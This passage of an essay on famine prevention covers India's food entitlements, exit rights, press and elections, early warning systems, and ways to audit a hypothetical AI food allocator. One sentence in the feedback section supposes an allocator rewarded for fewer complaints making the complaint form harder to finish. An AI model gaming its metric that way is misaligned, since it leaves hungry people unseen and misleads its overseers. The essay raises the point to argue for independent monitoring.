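India has tried to guarantee people a minimum of food that the officials who pay for it cannot take away. In 2001 a drought left people hungry in Rajasthan while government warehouses held tens of millions of tons of grain. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the constitutional right to life includes a right to food. That November the Court turned the benefits of eight existing food programmes into legal entitlements and ordered states to serve cooked lunches in government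 primary schools. In 2004 it barred governments from ending or restricting the programmes without its permission.

Parliament followed with the National Food Security Act of 2013, which entitles up to 75% of rural people and 50% of urban people to subsidised grain, usually 5 kilograms per person a month. The poorest households each get 35 kilograms a month. If a state fails to supply the grain, it owes the family a cash allowance. The Act answers O'Neill's objection, because a hungry person knows whom to hold responsible. The grain has been free since 2023, and the food subsidy costs about 0.6% of national income.

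The economist Farzana Afridi (2010) found that the school lunches removed the daily protein deficiency of the pupils she studied and cut their calorie deficiency by almost 30%, for about three US cents a meal. Abhijeet Singh, Albert Park and Stefan Dercon (2014) found that in Andhra Pradesh the lunches made up for the harm that drought had done to young children's growth, which is closer to what a famine floor must do. Aditya Shrinivas, Kathy Baylis and Benjamin Crost (2025) estimated that the larger grain rations under the Act prevented stunting in about 1.8 million children. None of these studies measures famine deaths, and India had already gone decades without another famine on the scale of Bengal's before the Act.

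The guaranteed ration is also small. Five kilograms of grain a month provides about 600 calories a day, less than even the lowest survival benchmark used for China. It can supplement wages and home-grown food, but it could not keep alive someone who had neither. The guarantee also leaves out many people, because the government still sets coverage by the 2011 census. Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated in 2020 that population growth had left more than 100 million people without rations they should have had.

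The Act's most serious weakness is that governments are not liable for failing to supply food if war, flood, drought, fire, cyclone or earthquake disrupts the supply. The central government may declare whether this has happened. The legal guarantee can therefore lapse in the conditions that lead to famine. During the pandemic, the government instead increased rations, giving about 800 million people an extra 5 kilograms of food a month. The existing ration system made the increase possible, but the law did not require it.

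### Rights that do not depend on the planner

People are safer if they can also eat without the planner's help. Meng and colleagues write that by the eve of China's famine, the state was the "sole insurer" of people's food. Officials enforced the ban on storing food privately with campaigns against hidden grain. Meng and colleagues also point out that over 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in non-market economies. This figure alone does not show that the lack of markets caused the deaths, since these countries were also dictatorships and China's toll dominates the total.

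People would have other ways to get food if they had the right to keep some of what they grow, hold local reserves, move and trade. In the two-region quota example, the right to keep food would protect region A while taking little from the city. In a bad year, A produces 200 tons and needs 100, but the state takes 106, leaving it 6 tons short. If A could keep its first 100 tons, the state would take 100, and the city's supply would fall from 134 tons to 128, still well above the 100 it needs. Nobody would have to measure A's harvest in time or recalculate the plan, because the farmers would stop delivering once they were down to their own 100 tons.

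A reserve would work too. Region A has 44 tons more than it needs in a normal year and is 6 tons short in a bad one, so it could store 10 tons, lose a third to rats and damp, and still cover the shortfall. But the state must not treat the reserve as surplus. Jharkhand deducted recorded stocks from new deliveries, and an AI allocator with data on every household's grain could do the same everywhere. The law would have to forbid the allocator from counting private stocks as supply.

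Moving people can require less grain than sending grain to them. The allocator has to send 140 tons to feed C's people at home, but only 74 if they stay in A until the next harvest. If they could all move, the floor would require no sacrifice. But the old and sick often cannot travel, and crowded camps spread disease. Even so, people who can leave do not have to wait for anyone to notice that they are hungry, which is why the closed borders of 1933 were so dangerous.

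Evidence from China suggests that such rights saved lives. In the worst months many villagers secretly ate unripe grain in the fields, and the historian Ralph Thaxton, who interviewed survivors in a Henan village, thinks this saved many of them. From late 1960 the government restored household plots and then let rural markets reopen, while many local officials tolerated illegal trade. Anhui, which had suffered terribly, let families farm collective land under contract until Mao ended the practice in 1962. The death rate fell sharply in 1961 and was back to normal in 1962, although villages had less recorded grain left from the 1960 and 1961 harvests than from the 1959 harvest. Home-grown food and trade, which the records leave out, plausibly explain part of the fall. But the state also cut procurement and sent grain to the countryside in the same period, so nobody can say how many lives each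 change saved.

The right to leave may also affect how much food farms produce. In *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959–1961* (1990), Justin Yifu Lin argued that early collective farms worked because hard-working members could threaten to withdraw if others shirked. In his account, compulsory membership removed that threat in 1958, and output collapsed. Critics replied that many peasants had never really been free to withdraw. Their objection weakens Lin's explanation of the collapse, but not the general point that a farm has less reason to treat its members well if they cannot leave.

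Exit rights also have drawbacks. A state that lets farmers keep grain will collect less in bad years, and cheap rations can leak into private trade, as they did in Telangana. Exit rights also do little for people who own nothing. Labourers in Bengal could legally buy rice and walk to Calcutta, but many died on its streets because they arrived with no money. Freedom to trade even drew rice away from their villages, towards people who could pay more. Such people still need a guaranteed minimum, and somebody has to notice when they don't get it.

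## Which feedback channels would catch an error in time?

A family with a legal right to food can still starve if nobody learns that the food has not arrived. For a feedback channel to exist, someone must detect the harm, and the news must reach a person who has both the power and a reason to change the allocation. In 1959 Peng Dehuai warned Mao, who could have cut China's grain quotas but dismissed Peng instead.

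A feedback channel can't correct a larger share of errors than its weakest step lets through. Suppose that people detect and report 90% of an allocator's errors, that half of those reports reach someone with the power to act, and that this person acts on 40% of them. The channel then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of errors. Detecting and reporting every error would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the chance that the person acts would raise it to 36%.

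### Democracy, the press and famine

Sen's best-known claim about prevention is that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine. Rulers learn from newspapers what their own officials may be hiding, and they risk losing elections if they do nothing. In a 1981 lecture he said that India's government "cannot afford to fail to take prompt action" when mass starvation threatens.

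Sen also thought that famines are easy to prevent once a government wants to. They rarely affect more than about a tenth of a population, and a government can quickly restore those people's purchasing power, for example by paying them to build roads. *Elements of Amartya Sen on Fatalism, Famines and Democracy* (Segalerba, 2022) quotes Sen calling the distance between rulers and ruled a crucial feature of famines. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, but the risk of losing an election gives them a reason to prevent famine.

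Comparing states within India is a better test of whether newspapers and elections help prevent famine than comparing India with China, because Indian states share a constitution but differ in how many people read newspapers and vote. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence in 1947, while China had the deadliest on record, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Comparing democracies with other countries is also a weak test, because most democracies have been too rich to have famines under any government.

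### Newspapers and relief in India

Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, studied 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They start with a model of a politician who helps people after a disaster only if this improves the chance of re-election. The politician adds effort until one more unit brings in just enough votes to be worth its cost:

γσ ÷ [2(b − a)(1 − γ)] × [βpₑ + (1 − β)qₑ] × Ω = 1.

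Here γ is the share of the population vulnerable to disasters, σ is their turnout, β is the share of vulnerable people hit by this disaster, and Ω is the value of staying in office. When the government helps slightly more, pₑ is how many more of the people hit learn of its help, and qₑ is the same measure for vulnerable people who were not hit. Newspapers raise both. Voters who are not vulnerable choose on ideology, and the incumbent's share of their votes can fall anywhere in a range 2(b − a) wide.

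Because the terms in the model are multiplied together, the politician does nothing if the vulnerable do not vote, if they never hear about the relief, or if the politician is certain to win or lose. The model also predicts less effort when the vulnerable are a small share of the population, which suggests that politicians would do less for a small group that an AI allocator leaves out.

To test the model, Besley and Burgess compared each state with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all of India. They measured how much more grain a state distributed after a poor harvest and how much more it spent on relief after floods. At median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. At the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was 2.28%. States with higher voter turnout and closer political competition also responded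 more, but richer states did not distribute more food or spend more on relief.

Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the result, and those in English and Hindi had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that newspaper circulation simply reflects education or wealth. A regional paper is more likely to report a local crop failure, and in a language the people affected can read.

However, the extra grain distributed replaced little of the lost harvest. The states grew an average of 218 kilograms of grain per person a year and distributed about 20 kilograms through public channels. A 10% fall in production removed about 22 kilograms per person, and a 2.28% rise in distribution replaced less than half a kilogram. Most of these bad harvests threatened no famine, and governments may do far more in a severe drought. The study is good evidence that newspapers and elections make governments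 more responsive, but it does not show that the response would be enough to prevent a famine.

Voters also have short memories. Cole, Andrew Healy and Eric Werker found that Indian voters punished a government less for bad weather if it provided generous relief, but considered only the year before the election. A government therefore has less reason to respond to a drought that comes just after an election.

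The press is also better at exposing sudden disasters than persistent hunger. India had ended famines, but Sen's *Food entitlement and agricultural production* reports that 40% to 60% of children in South Asia were undernourished, compared with 20% to 40% in sub-Saharan Africa. An AI system that wrongly cut off a few families in every village might attract no more attention than ordinary poverty does.

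### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

Critics of Sen's claim point to three hunger crises under elected governments. In 1966, drought ruined much of the harvest in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India. Officials counted fewer than 2,500 starvation deaths, and Sen's defenders believe relief largely averted a famine. Critics reply that officials recorded deaths badly and acted late. Bihar declared a famine only in April 1967, after an election had brought a new coalition to power. Large shipments of American wheat also helped limit the deaths.

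Malawi had held competitive elections since 1994. Floods damaged its maize in 2001, but official estimates showed large crops of cassava and sweet potatoes, so the total food supply looked adequate. The state had also sold nearly all its grain reserve. Maize prices rose severalfold. Churches and newspapers reported hunger months before the president declared a disaster in February 2002. Estimates of deaths range from several hundred to several thousand.

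In Niger, drought and locusts damaged the 2004 harvest, and millet became too expensive for many families. President Mamadou Tandja, who had just won re-election, dismissed reports of famine as false propaganda. The government at first preferred selling subsidised grain to giving it away. Foreign donors largely ignored appeals until television showed starving children in July 2005. Researchers disagree about whether to call the crisis a famine, partly because many children in Niger are malnourished and die even in ordinary years.

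None of these crises killed nearly as many people as the famines in Bengal or China, so they do not refute Sen's claim about major famines. But the claim is hard to test, because his defenders can always say that a democracy that had a famine was not "functioning" or that the famine was not "major". In *Democracy and Famine* (2011), the political scientist Olivier Rubin argues that democratic politics can delay relief as well as speed it up. The evidence best supports the weaker claim that elections and a free press make mass starvation much less likely but do not ensure that help comes early.

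Newspapers can also fail when they are free to publish. Bengal had an elected provincial government but was under wartime censorship. Ó Gráda notes that *The Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language daily, repeated the official line for months before it published photographs of the famine in August 1943.

### How early warning works

Reporters usually arrive once people are visibly starving, but early warning systems try to forecast hunger months earlier. The best known is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, which the United States set up in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa. Its analysts combine satellite images, crop reports, food prices, information about conflict and local knowledge of how each group earns its living, so they track entitlements as well as harvests. According to FEWS NET (2025), its forecasts extend eight months ahead and are updated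 monthly.

A famine forecast depends on assumptions about rain, prices, fighting and aid. In September 2026 the IPC warned that displaced people around Baidoa in Somalia could face famine in a plausible worst case. By November the severe floods in that scenario had not come, and IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) withdrew the warning, although it still put these people in the phase just below famine. The September warning was not necessarily a mistake. If each warning is issued at a one-in-four chance of famine, about three in four will look like false alarms, yet it may still be right to send food every time.

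FEWS NET went offline on 30 January 2025. Chase-Lubitz (2025), in *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*, attributed the shutdown to the Trump administration's order to stop work on foreign aid. Alex de Waal told NPR (2025) that it was like a hospital suddenly losing its X-ray machines. The website returned in late June, but analysts had to fill gaps in the data from the months they had not been working. In August the State Department had still not answered NPR's questions about why it had ended and restarted the service (NPR, 2025).

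NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular briefing in August 2026 and had not reported on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025. The US government had already cut aid to those three countries, and Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, said he thought it did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

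Konyndyk's account of the motive is plausible but unproven. Whatever the motive, the arrangement was fragile because one government paid for both the relief and the best measure of whether that relief was enough. The IPC and the World Food Programme publish their own data, but governments that fear a famine declaration can restrict where surveyors work.

### Warnings without relief

Better forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records that analysts warned of a crisis in Somalia for 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. One warning, in March, specifically mentioned famine. Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* compares such warnings with donations to Somalia's appeal and shows that donors gave most of the year's money after the declaration. About 258,000 people died, roughly half of them before the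 declaration.

Donors hesitated partly because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia, and aid agencies feared prosecution under American law if it seized their supplies. More generally, according to a summary by the research service GSDRC, governments act early only if they expect a political reward for preventing a famine or a penalty for failing to. Somalis could not vote for or against the foreign governments that paid for their food.

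Donors did better when drought returned in 2017. They sent money without waiting for a declaration and let staff in the region make more of the decisions, and Somalia avoided famine. But in January 2026 the United States froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia after accusing officials there of seizing food. By late August, according to Konyndyk, the World Food Programme was feeding 350,000 Somalis a month on half rations, down from about two million.

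A World Health Organization statement on allAfrica (2026) about the IPC's October alert for Sudan listed inadequate funding among the causes of the growing famine risk there. The aid agency IRC said in *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* that child malnutrition in two South Darfur camps was already above the famine threshold. A UN official told Schoenthaler that aid to the five countries in greatest danger had fallen by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, and that the cuts were also making it harder to collect data. Funding cuts therefore weaken famine warnings as well as relief.

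One remedy for a missing motive to act is to make payment automatic, though someone still has to check the rule that triggers it. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union that used a computer model to decide when to pay. In the drought of 2015–16, the model at first calculated that no payment was due because it was based on a slow-ripening maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months after Malawi had declared an emergency.

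### Officials who expected a phone call

Telangana, the Indian state that wrongly cancelled many families' ration cards, also produced some of the best evidence that monitoring works. In May 2018 it began giving 5.7 million farmers cheques worth about $0.9 billion in total, to spend on seed, fertiliser and labour before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers organised the deliveries. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. The state told them that a call centre would ask at least 100 of their farmers whether they had received the money, and would report the answers to the officers and their supervisors.

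| Share of farmers who cashed their cheque | Other officers | Officers who expected calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monsoon | 69% | about 71% |
| By late September | 83% | about 84% |

The warning reduced the number of farmers who never got their money by 7.8%. The calls led to an extra $1 million reaching farmers and cost about $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar. The share of farmers who cashed their cheques rose about twice as much among those with the least land as it did on average. Farmers without a listed phone number seem to have gained as much as the others, although the call centre could not ring them.

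The officers and their supervisors received the reports only in July, after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The improvement must therefore have come from officers working harder because they expected to be monitored. The monitoring cost little and worked, but about 16% of farmers still got nothing, and the state government had a strong interest in the scheme because an election was approaching. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that monitoring helps only where leaders want better results.

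This kind of effort would not carry over directly to an AI allocator, because a program that calculates rations does not work harder when someone plans to check the results. The prospect of calls could still make the agency's staff more careful, and the answers could show engineers what to correct, but only if they arrived while there was still time to change the allocation.

### Five ways to check an AI allocator

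No single channel is fast, complete and hard to manipulate.

| Channel | Speed | Does it cover people missing from the allocator's records? | How hard is it to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Days to years | Only if they know they can apply | Easy if the allocator's own agency decides them |
| Random household surveys | Weeks | Yes, if surveyors choose homes from a map | Hard if outsiders choose the homes |
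| Independent mortality data | Months after food runs out | Yes, if surveyors count everyone | Hard to fake, but governments can block surveys |
| Food prices and wages | Days | Partly | Hard in open markets, easy where officials set prices |
| Outside audit | Months, but can begin before launch | Only if auditors have other data | Depends on the auditors' access |

Appeals rely on the people with the least time and money to start them. Muralidharan and colleagues report that Indians registered only 8,292 complaints about the ration system between 2012 and 2016, although it served hundreds of millions of people and about a third of its grain went missing. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an allocator works well. But an appeal can correct an error about a single family that surveys are unlikely to find, such as mistaking a rickshaw puller for a car owner.

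Surveys are better at finding common errors. If an allocator has wrongly cut off 2% of families in a district, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.95. If the error affects one family in a thousand, the sample must include about 3,000 families to have the same chance. An agency therefore needs both surveys and appeals. Phone surveys are cheaper than visits, but in Telangana only 61% of the farmers had a listed number, and the call centre completed interviews with fewer than half of those it tried to reach.

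Deaths are the strongest evidence of serious harm, but they come after the other signs. Suppose a district of 100,000 people normally has 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, and famine raises the rate to 2. Surveyors who ask about deaths among 3,000 people over the past 90 days would expect to hear of 54 instead of 13 or 14, a difference far too large to be chance. By then the district would have lost 1,350 more people than usual. Mortality data are most useful for exposing a government or company that denies all the earlier signs.

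Food prices change within days and reflect purchases by people no agency has registered. They can still fail to reveal a famine, because labourers who lose their wages stop buying food, which may even lower the price of grain. An agency should therefore track how many people are finding work and how much food a day's wage buys. The second measure would have revealed the danger in Bengal by late 1942. If an AI allocator replaced the food market, the price signal would disappear, as it did in China.

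An outside audit is the only one of the five channels that can find a fault before anyone goes hungry. Auditors can read an optimiser's objective, run the optimiser on invented districts and look for people who get nothing. They would notice if it sent no grain to places with bad roads. They would be less likely to notice a village missing from the data, unless they compared the allocator's records with an independent count. In the American health programme, researchers found the bias because they could compare the scores with patients' actual illnesses. Auditors also need legal access to the system and the power to stop it, since a critical report is easy to ignore.

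### Feedback that only the allocator collects

An allocator that monitors itself by surveying the people in its records will miss anyone those records leave out, even if it can contact every registered family and analyse millions of replies. Suppose a district has 100,000 families. The allocator has no record of 5,000 of them, so they get no food. It also fails to feed 1% of the other 95,000, or 950 families. A survey of registered families would find that 1% had no food, while the true figure for the district would be almost 6%. Surveying ten times as many registered families would make the 1% estimate more precise but would still leave out the 5,000.

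A wrong record can also appear to confirm itself. If an allocator has listed a living pensioner as dead, it will stop her pension and not check whether the money arrived. Two systems that use the same faulty database will agree, so agreement between AI systems is weak evidence unless their data come from different sources.

If engineers reward an allocator for reducing complaints, it could do so by feeding people better or by making the complaint form harder to finish. The people who run it have similar incentives, because they can lose a contract or an election over its errors. Another organisation should therefore choose the survey sample, hold the raw answers and publish the results. Its funding should not depend on the agency it checks, or it could lose that funding, as FEWS NET did.

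The allocator's own data can still show within hours that a payment failed or that nobody in a village has collected grain for a week, and staff can then visit. But the data can't establish that there are no faults.

### How harm grows with delay and scale

The damage from an error depends on how many people it affects and how long it lasts. If an allocator serves N people, wrongly cuts off a share e of them and takes D days to restore their food, and if their own stores last s days, the number of days that people spend without food is

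N × e × (D − s).

If D is less than s, nobody runs out. The table assumes that the allocator wrongly cuts off 1% of people and that their stores last two weeks.

| Time until correction | Hungry days, 1 million people served | Hungry days, 100 million people served |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 0 |
| 28 days | 140,000 | 14 million |
| 56 days | 420,000 | 42 million |
| 90 days | 760,000 | 76 million |

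Doubling the delay in correcting the error from 28 to 56 days triples the harm, because the first 14 days cause none. Deaths would more than triple, since people can survive a short period without food but not a long one. The poorest families have the smallest food stores, so even a correction after 14 days could come too late for them.

Some errors also spread over time. Suppose a system wrongly removes another 10,000 people from the ration rolls every month. If officials correct the error at the end of the third month, people will have lost 10,000 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 60,000 monthly rations. If officials take 12 months, which is four times as long, people will have lost 780,000 rations, or 13 times as many.

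Putting everyone under one system can make failures rarer but much larger, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose 100 districts of a million people each run their own allocators, and each allocator has a 1% chance a year of an error that cuts off food to 2% of its people. On average, one district fails each year and 20,000 people lose their food. If a single allocator with the same chance of error serves all 100 million people, the yearly average is still 20,000, but there is a 1% chance each year that two million people lose their food at once.

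With separate systems, a relief agency that can feed 100,000 people would be overwhelmed only if at least six systems failed in the same year, which happens less than once in a thousand years if the errors are independent. If the single system failed, the agency could feed only one in 20 of the people affected. Separate systems lose this advantage if they all use the same model or database, because they could then fail together.

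A single system also has advantages. If an error cut off food to two million people, it would be noticed quickly, and one correction could help them all. A large agency can also afford better engineers and auditors. The case for central control is therefore strongest where errors are easy to reverse. If an error could kill people within weeks, a country should keep some independent sources of food and introduce changes in a few districts first.

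### Food while a case is in dispute

Even a good appeals process takes time, so it matters whether people keep receiving aid while they wait. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let officials stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those recipients might have other support. By that reasoning, people should get a hearing before their food is cut off.

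Continuing a family's rations while it disputes a decision need not take much extra grain. In the earlier example of a state with a million card-holding families, the software correctly flagged 45,000 ineligible families and wrongly flagged 19,000 eligible ones. Suppose each family receives 20 kilograms of grain a month, every flagged family disputes the decision and the state takes three months to review the cases. Continuing the rations would give 2,700 tons to ineligible families, about 1% of the programme's yearly grain. It would also keep 19,000 eligible families from losing three months of grain.

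Continuing rations during a dispute also gives officials a reason to hire enough reviewers to settle it quickly, because the state must keep supplying grain until the case is decided. If rations stopped, the state would save grain by delaying. The protection would be much weaker if the state later reclaimed the grain from everyone who lost a case, because families with good claims might be too frightened to dispute anything.

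The rule does not help people who were never receiving food. A new applicant or an unregistered family would need a temporary ration while officials checked the claim. Individual disputes also cannot correct a faulty objective. If a random survey found that more than a set share of a district lacked food, the law could require the agency to send emergency rations to everyone there before anyone knew which part of the allocator had failed. This would require a grain reserve, because otherwise the extra rations would come out of other people's minimum.

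During a dispute, an AI allocator should by default give people enough food to live on, even if the last plan gave them less. If it kept its last allocation after a drought, it could do harm similar to that done by China's fixed quotas, which were also a default.
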